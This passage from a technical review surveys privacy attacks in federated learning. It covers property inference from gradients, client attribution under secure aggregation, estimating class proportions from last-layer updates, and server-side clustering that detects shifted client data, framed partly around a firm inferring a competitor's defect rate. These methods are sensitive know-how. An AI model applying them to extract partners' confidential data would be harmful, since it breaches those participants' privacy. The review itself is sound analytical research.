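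Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, write out the same product for a whole network. Their formulas also show that the gradient of a neuron's bias, the constant added to its input, is $\delta_i$ alone. For a batch of one example, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives $h_j$ exactly, provided the error isn't zero. For a batch of $B$ examples, the observer sees only the average of the products:

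$$\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\delta_i^{(b)}\,h_j^{(b)}.$$

This average no longer reveals individual activations, but it can still reveal what the batch has in common. Suppose neuron $j$ has an activation of about 0.8 for faces with sunglasses and 0.1 for faces without. If the errors at neuron $i$ average 0.05 and do not depend on the sunglasses, the gradient is about 0.04 for a batch with sunglasses and 0.005 for a batch without. In a real batch, errors for men and women may have opposite signs and partly cancel. Sunglasses would then make the gradient vary more widely in both the positive and negative directions. Max pooling should still detect this, because wider variation tends to raise the largest value in a block.

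All of this requires some neurons to respond to sunglasses. Melis and colleagues looked for such responses by plotting the representations of photos in a network trained to recognise gender. They used t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a plane while keeping similar vectors close together. In the lower layers, the photos grouped by race, the property the observer wanted to infer. They grouped by gender only in a higher layer. Presumably the lower layers must represent a face in fairly general terms before the upper layers can extract what matters for the task.

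Another experiment also supports this mechanism, for which one plot of one network is weak evidence on its own. The observer trained its copy of the model to recognise both gender and the presence of a particular person, and sent the resulting updates to the server. The joint model then separated that person's photos more clearly, and the AUC rose as the observer gave more weight to recognising the person. Here the observer deliberately changes what the joint model learns instead of only watching. It still sends valid messages, so it counts as honest-but-curious in the cryptographic sense.

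The inference does not seem to require overfitting. On a set of student-written texts, the AUC for inferring the author's gender reached 0.98 after two passes through the data, while the joint model's accuracy on unseen texts was still improving.

Text models also leak words directly through non-zero gradient entries, as McMahan and colleagues pointed out. Melis and colleagues used these words to infer which kind of doctor a batch of reviews was about, with almost perfect AUC. For obstetricians, the most predictive words included "pregnancy" and "delivery".

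### Watching a property come and go

An observer can apply the classifier at every iteration to infer when a property enters and leaves the training data. Melis and colleagues first tested this on 18,000 photos from the People in Photo Album (PIPA) dataset, each showing one to three people. The joint model learned to detect whether a photo contained a young adult, while the observer tried to infer whether the people in it were all of the same gender. Training lasted 2,500 iterations, and batches with the "same gender" property appeared only from iteration 500 to 1,500. The plot of the classifier's scores shows a clear rise when these batches began and a clear fall when they ended.

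The second test used FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photos, with gender recognition as the joint task. The target's photos showed one person in iterations 0 to 500 and 1,500 to 2,000, and another person in iterations 500 to 1,000 and 2,000 to 2,500. The remaining batches mixed other people. The observer trained a classifier for each of these two people and one for a third person who never appeared. The first two classifiers each gave their highest scores when their person appeared, while the third gave very low scores throughout. So the classifiers were responding to particular faces, not just to a change in the data.

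Both tests were easy for the observer because the property arrived abruptly and stayed for hundreds of iterations, and the observer saw the gradient of one batch at a time. Melis and colleagues plot the scores but do not report how many iterations the observer would need to detect the property, or how often it would raise a false alarm. The survey *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) points out that constantly changing training data weaken the inference, because the property appears unpredictably and the updates become harder to tell apart. It also describes a later attack in which the observer poisons the joint model, distorting its decision boundary for data with the property, to find out if and when the property appears.

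Melis and colleagues consider timing particularly sensitive because an observer can match it with events outside training. If a stranger's face first appears right after a partner uploads photos from a trip, the observer learns something about the trip. Domingo-Ferrer is more sceptical about property inference in general, because a fact about a whole dataset, such as whether its images are noisy, rarely exposes any one person in it. He makes an exception for federated learning when a client's data concern only one or a few people, such as health measurements on their owner's phone. But his argument is about personal privacy, so it does little to reassure a manufacturer. Brunner and Montuoro expect companies to worry about global statistics and trends in their data even more than about individual records.

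### More clients and longer rounds

With more than two clients, the target's gradient is mixed with everyone else's. Melis and colleagues tested this with 4 to 30 participants, where only the target and the observer had data with the property. On face photos, the AUC was around 0.8 with 12 participants and declined with more. For some review authors, the AUC stayed high even with 30, probably because their unusual word combinations remained detectable in the combined gradient.

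With an AUC of 0.8, an observer that accepted false alarms on 5% of ordinary batches would catch only about a third of the batches with the property, assuming the scores with and without the property followed bell curves of equal width. A lasting change is much easier to catch because the observer can average scores over several iterations. Averaging over ten would raise the detection rate to about 98% if the errors in different iterations were independent, which they may not be. Melis and colleagues average scores over iterations to judge a target's whole dataset.

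FedAvg reveals less to an observer, because each client trains on its entire dataset before sharing an update. To produce labelled examples, the observer has to simulate a whole round. It uses its own data to simulate the other clients' training and averages the results, both with and without the property in one client's share. Melis and colleagues ran this attack on FaceScrub with three and with five participants. In eight trials, 80% of one participant's photos showed the target person, and in eight control trials none did.

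For two people, the scores were much higher when the person was present, but classifiers trained in the same way failed for two others. Melis and colleagues suggest that inference fails if the model doesn't separate the relevant features internally. This is plausible, but they didn't check it by examining the representations of the four faces. An observer would also need to test each classifier on held-out simulated rounds to know beforehand which faces it would work for. A low score from an untested classifier is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent.

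In their last timing experiment, the observer and one other client trained a model for 250 rounds. A third client then joined, and all its photos showed one person. The scores for that person jumped from around 0 to almost 1 right after it joined. (Melis and colleagues call these values AUC scores, but an AUC near 0 would mean that the classifier ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, so they are presumably the classifier's output probabilities.)

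The score may have jumped because of the face in the new client's photos, or because adding any client changes the averaged update. Melis and colleagues describe no control run in which a client without those photos joined, but their earlier trials, which kept the number of participants fixed, show that the face alone can raise the score. In a stable partnership between companies, an existing client's data is more likely to change than a new client is to join. Melis and colleagues tested such a change only with single-batch gradients.

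### Working out whose data it is

With two clients, there is only one possible source. With more, the observer may learn that the property is present in someone's data without learning whose, or whether the data with the property are spread over several clients. Melis and colleagues suggest using outside knowledge, such as which client knows the person in the photos or which has just joined.

Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, found a way to attribute some properties to individual clients from summed updates alone when a different group of clients takes part each round. Their detector computes its score as a weighted sum of the update's entries, so the score of the summed updates equals the sum of the clients' scores, which would not be true of a random forest. If clients A and B together score 5, B and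 C score 7, and A and C score 6, then A must have 2, B 3 and C 4.

Kerkouche and colleagues also trained a new detector every round, whereas Melis and colleagues pooled gradients from many iterations. Kerkouche and colleagues found that the trace of a single record was clear early in training, when gradients are large, and faded later. Accounting for this when they combined the rounds gave steadier results.

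In the main experiments by Kerkouche and colleagues, ten of 50 clients took part in each of 300 rounds. Five of the 50 either held a particular record or sabotaged the training. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well their method identified these five. The score is high only if the method finds most of them and flags few other clients. The lowest F1 score they report for their method across these scenarios is 0.69. The method needed about twice as many rounds as there were clients. It was less accurate with 100 and 200 clients, but its accuracy fell less than that of a rival method that tried to reconstruct each client's full update. For one kind of sabotage, the rival's F1 score fell from 1.00 with 50 clients to 0.21 with 200.

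This overcomes the limit on attribution more for networks of phones than for small groups of firms. If the same four manufacturers take part in every round, every equation contains the same sum, so additional rounds can't separate their contributions. The method also assumes that a client either has the property throughout training or never has it, so it can identify which clients have the property but not when it entered their data.

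A server that receives each client's model separately can examine each one directly. Li, Arazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, propose using this access to check which clients have trained on a given person's data. They still use a trained classifier, but feed it representations instead of gradients. The server trains some models with the person's data and some without, then runs other examples from the same person through them. It trains the classifier to tell from the resulting representations which models had the person's data. The classifier's average accuracy over 50 people reached 0.88 on the best of three datasets.

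Li and colleagues see this attack as an auditing tool too, which could check whether clients use data they shouldn't have. The attack examines only the first round, because averaging soon spreads traces of the person to every client's model. Such an audit would therefore miss data that a client adds later.

### Finding only what one looks for

All of these methods need labelled examples of the property. These are easy to get for a common property such as gender, where any large collection of labelled photos will do. To detect a particular person in the data, the observer needs photos of that person. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), an early survey, suggests that this requirement may rule out the attack when the clients are consumers' devices.

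The problem is harder for a manufacturer spying on a competitor. To recognise that the competitor has switched to a new alloy, it would need sensor logs from production with that alloy, and if the alloy is a trade secret it won't have any. But it could prepare to detect a change in the competitor's defect rate by resampling its own logs to contain more or fewer defects. *Fed-Listing* (2026) uses a similar method to infer how common each class is in a client's data. It splits auxiliary data into different class mixtures, simulates federated training on them and trains a classifier on the resulting gradients. In *IntraShuffler* (2026), a model trained on auxiliary data infers similarly coarse properties even from anonymous updates with added noise. The defences that Melis and colleagues tried, such as sharing fewer gradients, did not stop their attack either.

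An observer that prepares for the wrong change can miss the changes that occur. In the FaceScrub timeline, the target's data changed four times, but the output of the classifier for the third person stayed low throughout. An observer with only that classifier would have concluded that nothing had happened. Kerkouche and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors have the same limitation, and add that a client that knows which detector is in use can try to evade it.

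An observer could train classifiers for many properties at once, but each one adds false alarms, and a change nobody anticipated would still have no classifier. Brunner and Montuoro instead look for any sudden departure from the model's usual trend. This requires no labelled examples, but it doesn't reveal what changed.

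## Reading class proportions from the last layer's gradient

An observer can compute the share of each class in a partner's data without training a classifier to recognise it, because this share is closely related to the gradient of the network's last layer. For example, a manufacturer can estimate a competitor's defect rate with no examples other than its own logs of defective and sound runs.

Security researchers call this label distribution inference. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) defines its goal as inferring the class shares, here $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$, where $\pi_j$ is the fraction of the target's examples with label $j$.

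### The gradient of a bias

The last layer of a classification network computes a score $q_j$ for each class $j$: a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a bias $b_j$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is low when the correct label $y$ gets a high probability:

$$p_j(x)=\frac{e^{q_j}}{\sum_n e^{q_n}},\qquad \ell=-\log p_y(x)=-q_y+\log\sum_n e^{q_n}.$$

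Raising $b_j$ by a small amount raises $q_j$ by the same amount. The first term of the loss then changes only if $j$ is the correct label, and the derivative of the second term is $p_j(x)$. So for one example

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j}=p_j(x)-\mathbf 1[y=j],$$

where $\mathbf 1[y=j]$ is 1 if the example has label $j$ and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all the client's examples gives

$$g_j=\bar p_j-\pi_j.$$

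The gradient of the bias for class $j$ is the average probability that the network assigns to $j$, minus the actual share of $j$ in the data. Training moves against the gradient, so a bias rises when its class is more common than the network predicts.

An untrained classifier for the ten digits gives every digit a probability of about 0.1. On balanced data, each digit's share of the examples is also 0.1, so all ten bias gradients are about zero. If even digits rise to 80% of the data, each even digit has a share of 0.16 and a gradient of $0.1-0.16=-0.06$, while each odd digit has a share of 0.04 and a gradient of $+0.06$. An observer who sees these gradients and knows that the network is untrained can subtract them from 0.1 to recover the shares. An observer who sees only an update first has to divide it by the learning rate, which partners in a joint project would normally know.

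The gradients of the last layer's weights carry the same information. The gradient of the weight from activation $h_l$ to class $j$ is $(p_j-\mathbf 1[y=j])\,h_l$. In many networks activations are never negative, so the signs of these gradients reveal the label of a single example. *EC-LDA* (2025) credits this observation to a 2020 method called iDLG. A batch mixes the contributions of many examples, so the observer needs the sizes of the gradients as well as their signs.

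### What spoils the exact reading

The subtraction works for an untrained network because the observer knows $\bar p_j$ without seeing the data. After some training, $\bar p_j$ depends on the target's examples. Suppose the digit classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8 on average and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other nine. With 80% even digits, the gradients are about $-0.013$ for each even digit and $+0.013$ for each odd digit, instead of $-0.06$ and $+0.06$. An observer who still subtracted them from 0.1 would conclude that 57% of the data were even digits. A perfect classifier's gradients would all be zero whatever the class mix, although in practice a small gradient can still change direction when the data change.

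When the client makes several passes through its data, later steps change the biases less than the first one does. The biases of its common classes rise during training, so the network predicts those classes more often and $\bar p_j$ approaches $\pi_j$. If only the biases could change, they would stop moving once those of the even digits were about 1.39 (the logarithm of 0.16/0.04) above those of the odd digits. Multiplying the first step's gradient by the number of steps would therefore overstate the total change, and dividing the total change by the number of steps would understate the class imbalance.

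Averaging over clients dilutes the effect of a change in one client's data. If one of ten equally large clients moves from balanced data to 80% even digits, another client that subtracts its own contribution sees the pooled share of even digits among the other nine rise from 50% to 53%. With only two clients, the subtraction gives the other client's bias update, so a client can use methods designed for a server.

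### Correcting for the network's errors

Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, replace the assumption of an untrained network with an estimate of the errors it makes on each class. Let $S_{n,j}$ be the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ when the correct label is $n$. They call this "erroneous confidence". An example of class $j$ pulls the bias gradient down by the total probability it gives to wrong classes, and an example of any other class pushes it up by the probability it wrongly gives to $j$. The expected gradient is therefore

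$$g_j=\sum_{n\neq j}\pi_n S_{n,j}-\pi_j\sum_{n\neq j}S_{j,n}.$$

The observer runs its own labelled examples through the global model to estimate the table of $S_{n,j}$. It then uses least squares to find the shares that best fit the observed gradients, requiring that no share is negative and that they add up to 1. This method closely resembles the black-box shift estimation of Lipton and colleagues, but uses average probabilities in place of the confusion matrix.

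For the factory, suppose that partway through training the network gives sound runs an average probability of 0.1 of being defective, and gives defective runs an average probability of 0.4 of being sound. If a fraction $q$ of the target's runs are defective, the gradient of the "defective" bias is $0.1(1-q)-0.4q=0.1-0.5q$. A gradient of 0.09 means a defect rate of 2%, and a gradient of 0.075 means 5%.

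When a client takes several local steps, the error table changes from one step to the next. The observing server can compute the table for the global model it sent out and for the model the client returned, but not for the models in between. Chen and Vikalo therefore simulate the steps in between. They guess the number of examples of each class, calculate how training on that mix would shift the network's average scores at each step, and compare the predicted end state with the actual one. If the predicted table doesn't match, they adjust the guess and repeat. Five repetitions were enough in their experiments.

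The tests used photos of house numbers (SVHN) and three collections of everyday objects (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet). The server had the batch size, the learning rate, the number of local passes and 100 labelled examples per class. Using only five examples per class lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 percentage points. With an untrained network, the method recovered at least 99.6% of the labels in a batch after one local step and at least 90% after ten. A rival method designed for untrained networks recovered as few as 65% after ten steps, probably because those steps train the network.

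The method recovered fewer labels as the joint model improved, falling to about 80% by the time the model reached 80% accuracy, though it still outperformed competing methods. Chen and Vikalo attribute the decline to shrinking gradients, which make the estimate more sensitive to noise. In their formulas, each local "epoch" covers only one batch, so the ten-epoch results are for ten training steps. A company that trains on thousands of examples in a round takes hundreds of steps, so the simulation would have to follow the network for much longer.

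### From one participant to simulated ones

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning*, had already studied the harder case of a client that sees only the global model. Secure aggregation also leaves only the global model visible. Their observer trains the current global model on its own examples of one label at a time and records how the weights leading to each output change. On handwritten digits (MNIST), training on a label raised the weights leading to that label's output by about 3.00 on average, and training on another label lowered them by about 0.25.

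The observer can use these two numbers to estimate how many clients hold a label. Suppose ten clients take part in a round and hold four labels each. If four of them hold the digit 7, the contributions to its weights add up to $4\times3-36\times0.25=3$, so the averaged weights rise by 0.3. If only three hold it, the sum is $3\times3-37\times0.25=-0.25$, and the weights fall slightly. The observer solves the same equation for the number of holders, so it does not take a small fall to mean that no client holds the label. It needs to know roughly how many labels each client has and how many clients the server selects, and it needs about as many examples of each label as a typical client holds.

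Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, ten of them selected in each round, on images of digits, everyday objects, facial expressions and skin lesions. The estimated number of selected clients holding a label was within one of the truth in 91% to 100% of rounds. These figures overstate the method's precision because, in the tests with ten labels, each client had three, four or five main labels chosen at random. Always guessing four clients would therefore have been within one of the truth about two thirds of the time. The method clearly extracts information, but it measures how many clients hold a label and reveals little about how many examples each has.

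Wang and colleagues' second method compares class sizes over the whole training process. The weights of rare and common classes respond differently to the observer's test training, and the difference became obvious when one class had about four times as many examples as another. They also sorted classes into groups with $Q$, $Q/4$ and $Q/5$ examples and recovered the exact grouping in at least 90% of runs. If the method needs a fourfold difference to work well, it is hard to see how it could separate the last two groups, which differ by only a quarter. Apart from that pair, the tests cover much larger differences than a shift from 50:50 to 60:40.

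Most later work assumes that the observer can see each client's model, as a server would. In *Decaf* (Dai, Zhou and Fu, 2024), the server first looks for classes that the client lacks. If a class is absent and activations are never negative, no weight leading to its output can rise, because all the examples push those weights down. The server then trains the global model separately on a few examples of each remaining class (two per class can be enough) and finds the mixture of the resulting changes that best matches the client's.

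Dai and colleagues used images of digits, clothing, objects, faces and skin cancer. When every class was present, the largest error for any class stayed below five percentage points. For a class with a true share of 10%, the estimate could still be anywhere between 5% and 15%.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispers of Data*, rely less directly on the last layer. Their server estimates the size of the target's dataset by varying the number of examples used to train a simulated client until its gradient has about the same norm as the target's. It then creates many virtual clients with datasets of about that size but different class mixtures, trains them alongside the real clients, and records their accuracy on each class after every round. Because a network usually generalises better on classes with more training examples, the server can train a recurrent neural network to predict the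 class mixture from these accuracies over time. It then applies this network to the accuracies of the target's models.

Ma and colleagues use four error measures, including the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute errors in all the class shares. It is 0 for a perfect estimate and at most 2. When the class sizes were within 10% of equal, their method's error was 0.044 on digits and clothing and 0.063 on news articles. Decaf, an earlier method, has lower errors in their table on digits (0.037) and news (0.049), although they claim a significant advantage over earlier methods here. The test is also too easy to show much, because an observer who always guessed equal shares would have an error of about 0.05 if the class sizes were spread evenly over the permitted range.

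The tests on unequal mixtures are more informative. The virtual-client method's error was between 0.06 and 0.11 on digits, clothing, facial expressions and news. Decaf did nearly as well on digits and clothing, but its error was 0.25 to 0.41 on facial expressions and 0.15 to 0.35 on news. Ma and colleagues built 1,200 virtual clients, used 900 to train their prediction network and tested it on the other 300. A real partner's class proportions might well be harder to estimate if its data look different from the auxiliary data.

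*Fed-Listing* applies the approach to graph neural networks, which classify an item partly by the items linked to it. The gradient is more complicated here because it also depends on each example's neighbours. The attacking server recorded last-layer updates from ten clients over 50 rounds and kept 20% of each dataset as auxiliary data. Three of the datasets were networks of scientific papers linked by citations, and the fourth was a network of computer products linked if customers buy them together.

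For clients with randomly split data, the L1 error ranged from 0.09 to 0.23. It was 0.78 to 1.68 when a client had only one class or one class dominated. In two of the four single-class tests, random guessing had a lower error. For clients with equal shares of each class, the error was 0.15 to 0.44, although guessing equal shares would have given no error. Replacing the auxiliary data with synthetic graphs raised the error for randomly split clients to between 0.29 and 0.71.

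*EC-LDA* achieved errors below 0.1 in all these graph tests, but its server shrinks the global model's parameters before sending them out. This makes it an active attack, which clients might detect and which can harm the joint model. The results show that updates can reveal the class mix almost exactly if the server chooses the model that clients train on, but a client that follows the protocol can't choose that model.

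### Reading the class mix from outputs alone

An observer can also use a model's outputs, without access to gradients or weights. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) consider an outsider who can send inputs to a model and see the probabilities it returns. The owner then trains the model further on newly collected data. The outsider sends the same 100 probe inputs before and after this update and subtracts one set of probabilities from the other. With ten classes, this gives 1,000 differences.

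To interpret these differences, the outsider trains a shadow model on similar data of its own. It then makes 10,000 copies and updates each with a different small set of examples whose class shares it knows. It runs the probe inputs through every copy and uses the results to train a network that predicts class shares from output differences. Salem and colleagues tested this network on 1,000 updates of a separately trained target model.

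For updates with a single new example, the method inferred the label with 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 68% on MNIST and 97% on a dataset of Instagram check-ins in New York. With 100 new examples, it identified the most common class 29% of the time on CIFAR-10, about three times as often as random guessing, and 89% of the time on the check-ins.

They measured the error in the full class mix with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. Compared with guessing the mix of another random sample, the method reduced the divergence by a factor of 2.5 on CIFAR-10, 2 on MNIST and 7.9 on the check-ins. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, all the new examples came from the original distribution, so their class shares varied only by chance. Always guessing the original shares would also halve the divergence there, because another random sample adds chance variation of its own. The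 method did no better than that constant guess on MNIST and only a little better on CIFAR-10.

Some other results are encouraging for an observer with a probe set. Using 10 probe inputs instead of 100 made the inference worse, but using up to 10,000 improved it by at most 3.5%. Using a shadow model with a different architecture made it less than 2% worse. The length of training before the update made less than 2% difference on MNIST, whereas Chen and Vikalo's gradient method got clearly worse as the joint model improved. When Salem and colleagues trained their probe-based method on check-ins from Los Angeles and applied it to New York, it still found the most common class in 89% of updates with 100 examples, though its estimates of the full class mix got worse.

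A federated client could follow this procedure more easily than an outsider, because it has the global model and can start its simulated updates from the real weights. But Salem and colleagues tested updates with at most 100 examples, all of them new, whereas many clients in a federated round may train on a mixture of old and new data. If partners replace their data in chunks, as Brunner and Montuoro assume, they would not mix old and new data, but the chunks would still be far larger than 100 examples.

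### From estimates to change detection

All these methods estimate a class mix at one time or over a whole training run. To detect a change, the observer has to estimate the mix in each round and compare it with earlier estimates. Servers already have a harmless reason to do this, because a joint model tends to neglect rare classes. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (2020) estimates the combined class mix from each round's updates and adjusts the loss function to compensate. *A Survey on Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (2023) describes continuous monitoring of this kind as client devices generate new data.

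*An Efficient Imbalance-Aware Federated Learning Approach for Wearable Healthcare* (2023) comes closest to a change detector. Its clients train only on a fixed number of their latest examples, so the class mix can vary strongly. The server estimates the mix from changes in the last layer's weights and tracks it with an autoregressive function, which predicts each value from earlier ones. An observer could make the same kind of prediction and flag any round whose estimate is far from it.

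Whether a subtle shift can be detected depends on the size of the errors in the estimated class proportions. For example, if even digits go from 50% to 60% of the data, the L1 distance between the old and new mix is 0.2. The table lists what the observers needed and how accurate they were.

| Method | Observer | Auxiliary data | Kinds of data | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Client that sees only the global model | Each class, about as much as one client holds | Digits, objects, faces, skin lesions | Number of holders within one of the truth in 91–100% of rounds |
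| Salem and colleagues | Outsider who sees only outputs | Thousands of similar examples | Digits, objects, check-ins | Most common of ten object classes correct in 29% of updates with 100 examples |
| Dai and colleagues | Server | As few as two examples per class | Digits, clothing, objects, faces, skin cancer | Largest class error below 0.05 if no class is missing |
| Chen and Vikalo | Server | 5 to 100 examples per class | House numbers, objects | At least 90% of labels on untrained models, about 80% at a model accuracy of 80% |
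| Ma and colleagues | Server | Enough to simulate hundreds of clients | Digits, clothing, faces, news | L1 error of 0.06–0.11 on unequal mixtures |
| *Fed-Listing* | Server | 20% of each dataset | Citation and purchase networks | L1 error of 0.09–0.23 on random splits |

At the accuracy that Ma and colleagues report, a shift from 50:50 to 60:40 between even and odd digits should usually be visible. With an L1 error of 0.1, the estimated share of even digits can be off by at most 0.05, so a change of 0.10 could go undetected only if the estimates before and after the shift were both off by the full 0.05 in opposite directions. If a method gets only 80% of the labels right, its L1 error can be as high as 0.4, twice the shift's L1 distance of 0.2.

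Errors that stay the same from round to round matter less, because they cancel when the observer compares estimates. For example, an observer with slightly unrepresentative auxiliary examples might always estimate a partner's defect rate one percentage point too high and still see it rise. Averaging several rounds before and after a suspected change would reduce random errors. The accuracy figures in the table measure distance from the truth, so they don't show how much the estimates fluctuate when the data stay the same. Setting a detection threshold would require measuring that fluctuation.

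Some of the fluctuation in the estimated proportions reflects real variation in the data. If a partner regularly replaces its data with a chunk of 100 new examples drawn from an even mix of two classes, the share of the first class will typically differ from 50% by about five percentage points. Even a perfect estimate could not reliably distinguish a shift to 60:40 from chance after one chunk. With 1,000 examples per chunk, the typical deviation is 1.6 percentage points, and the shift would be clear.

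The most accurate methods may not be the fastest at detecting a change. *Fed-Listing* and the virtual-client method combine many rounds into one estimate, assuming that the target's data stay the same throughout. To find when the data changed, the observer would have to train them on shorter windows, which would probably make them less accurate. Chen and Vikalo's method and Decaf can each work from a single round, so they are better suited to this task.

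Proportion estimates can also misrepresent other kinds of shift. In the factory example, the observer computes the defect rate from the gradient by assuming that the model gives sound runs an average defect probability of 0.1. Suppose the competitor introduces an unfamiliar alloy, which raises this average to 0.12 while the defect rate stays at 2%. The gradient rises from 0.09 to about 0.11. No possible defect rate gives that value in the observer's equation, and zero comes closest. The observer would notice a change but would mistake the new alloy for a fall in the defect rate to zero.

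## How servers notice that a client's data differ or have changed

A server that receives each client's update separately can compare them. If nine factories send similar updates and the tenth sends a very different one, the tenth's data probably differ too. The server can notice this without labelled examples of the difference or estimates of any client's class proportions. Secure aggregation prevents such comparisons because it reveals only the sum of the updates.

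Most of these methods were designed to make the joint model more accurate. They identify clients whose data don't fit with the rest, so that the server can train a separate model for them or give their updates less weight. Their experiments therefore mostly report the accuracy of the resulting models and rarely how often the server noticed a shift. Several cover only differences between clients that stay constant. To detect a change, a server would have to repeat the comparison every round and check whether any client has moved from its usual position relative to the others.

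### Angles between updates

In *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019), Sattler, Müller and Samek sort clients into groups by the angles between their updates. Their argument concerns the point where joint training has converged, so that the averaged gradient is zero. Suppose the clients' data come from two distributions with expected losses $R_1$ and $R_2$, which account for shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of all the data. At the converged model $w^*$,

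$$a_1\nabla R_1(w^*)+a_2\nabla R_2(w^*)=0.$$

Either both gradients are zero, or both are nonzero and point in exactly opposite directions. If both are zero, one model suits all the clients and their data are compatible. If they are opposite, each group's updates would move the model towards a different solution, and joint training stops only because the two gradients cancel.

Two clients' losses can conflict in a model with a single parameter $w$. If client A's loss is $(w-1)^2$ and client B's is $(w+1)^2$, the average loss is lowest at $w=0$. There A's gradient is −2 and B's is +2, so in every round each client's training moves its copy of the model away from 0, and averaging brings the model back. If the model instead has two parameters, and A's loss is $(w_1-1)^2$ and B's is $(w_2+1)^2$, the losses still differ, but both losses and both gradients are zero at $(1,-1)$.

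With two groups, the cosine similarity at a conflicting optimum is therefore 1 between clients of the same group and −1 between clients of different groups. This opposition is weaker with more groups, but Sattler and colleagues prove that one can always divide $k$ groups into two sets so that no cosine between the sets exceeds $\cos(\pi/(k-1))$, which is 0 for three groups and 0.5 for four. In networks with many parameters, the separation is usually much better than this worst case.

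Clients have limited data, so their gradients contain sampling error. Let $\gamma$ be the length of this error divided by the length of the true gradient. The cosine between two clients of the same group is then at least $1-2\gamma^2$, and with two groups the method is guaranteed to separate them correctly if $\gamma$ is below about 0.71. This condition is harder to meet when the groups conflict only slightly, because the gradients left at convergence are then smaller for the same sampling error.

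The angle alone can mislead. With two clients, the updates at convergence must add up to zero after weighting, so they point in opposite directions even if they consist only of noise. Sattler and colleagues therefore also check the lengths of the updates $\Delta_k$, and divide the clients only if the average update is short while at least one client's update is long:

$$\Big\|\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k\Big\|<\varepsilon_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_k\|\Delta_k\|>\varepsilon_2.$$

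They tried this test on handwritten digits with two clients and 1,000 rounds of training. In one run, the first client held all the digits from 0 to 4 and the second held all the digits from 5 to 9. In the other run, both clients held a random selection of all digits, but their labels conflicted because some were swapped, such as ones with sevens. The average update approached zero in both runs. The longer of the two client updates also shrank when the clients held different digits, but it stopped shrinking and even grew when their labels conflicted.

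Larger experiments used 20 clients in four groups, each group with a different pair of swapped labels. Separating the groups correctly by the angles took only 20 examples per client on digits and about 500 on CIFAR-10. About ten rounds of training were enough in both cases, so the model does not need to have fully converged. The clients' ordinary updates separated the groups better than exact gradients did.

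### Why conflicting labels show and subtle shifts may not

In the two-client experiment, the clients had no digits in common, which is the largest possible label shift, and the test is designed not to detect it. A network that can recognise all ten digits works for both clients, whatever mix of digits each holds. A shift from 50% to 60% even digits would affect the updates at convergence even less. It might make the client's updates longer for a few rounds, but the test applies only once the average update is short again.

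This test is better suited to the factory that tightens its tolerances. That factory now labels some runs "defective" that the other factories would still pass, and no single model can match both sets of labels. A rise in the defect rate could also cause a mild conflict if the sensor logs don't fully determine the outcome. In the earlier example, the same vibration pattern meant a 17% chance of a defect at the old rate and 34% at the new one, so the accurate prediction for the factory would differ from the one for its partners.

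Whether clients' data conflict depends on the model as well as the data. Sattler and colleagues gave each of 20 clients news articles on one of four topics and had them train a small network to predict the next word. The joint model's perplexity (roughly, the number of words it is choosing between) stayed at about 42. After the server grouped the clients by topic, perplexity fell below 36 for all of them. A larger network might have fit all four topics well, in which case the test would have found no conflict.

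Sattler and colleagues reject an earlier method that groups clients by Euclidean distance because it would also separate clients with compatible data. Separating them could help someone who wants to monitor partners, since data that have shifted subtly are usually still compatible with everyone else's.

A server could use part of Sattler and colleagues' system to look for changes over time, though they don't test this use. Each time the system divides the clients into groups, it saves the model from before the division and the updates that led to it. A new client trains from these saved models, and the server assigns it to the group with the most similar updates. An existing client could repeat this process every few weeks. If it ended up in a different group, its data would have changed.

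### Adding information about the data

Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues argue in *FEDDAG* (February 2026) that using gradients alone can put clients in the wrong groups when the data have many dimensions or differ between clients in various ways, and that waiting for convergence delays the grouping. In their method, each client first trains alone for two rounds of ten steps, then sends a random 1–2% of the entries of its update. The angles between these shortened updates are meaningful only if the clients start from the same weights and keep the same entries.

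Each client also sends its number of examples in each class and a few principal vectors per class, which are the directions that best summarise those examples. For every class, the server finds the smallest angle between one client's vectors and another's. The angle is set to 90° if only one of them has the class and 0° if neither does. Comparing class by class exposes conflicting labels, because runs that one factory calls "defective" and another calls "sound" would belong to different classes. The server uses learned weights to combine these angles with the angle between the clients' updates, and groups the clients by the result.

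Before averaging the class angles, the server gives more weight to classes whose sizes differ. The weight is based on the ratio of the logarithms of the two class sizes, which is 1.5 for 1,000 examples against 100 but only 1.03 for 600 against 500. Even with this weighting, a shift from 50:50 to 60:40 would hardly affect the similarity score, but the server could still notice it from the class sizes that the clients send.

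Pramanik and colleagues tested FEDDAG on clients that each had only some of the classes. The models reached 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96.8% on images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), against 72.8% and 87.0% for the method of Sattler and colleagues. Another gradient-based method reached 89.7% and 94.0%, and FEDDAG's figures benefit from an extra network component that shares features between groups, so these gaps don't show that gradients are poor evidence. Clients that merely lack some classes are also compatible in the sense of Sattler and colleagues, so their method may not have separated them.

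### Activation patterns on a shared probe set

The angle between two updates shows how the parameters moved, but not how the model now processes its inputs. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues, May 2026) examines this directly by having the server run a probe set through both the global model it sent out and the model each client returned.

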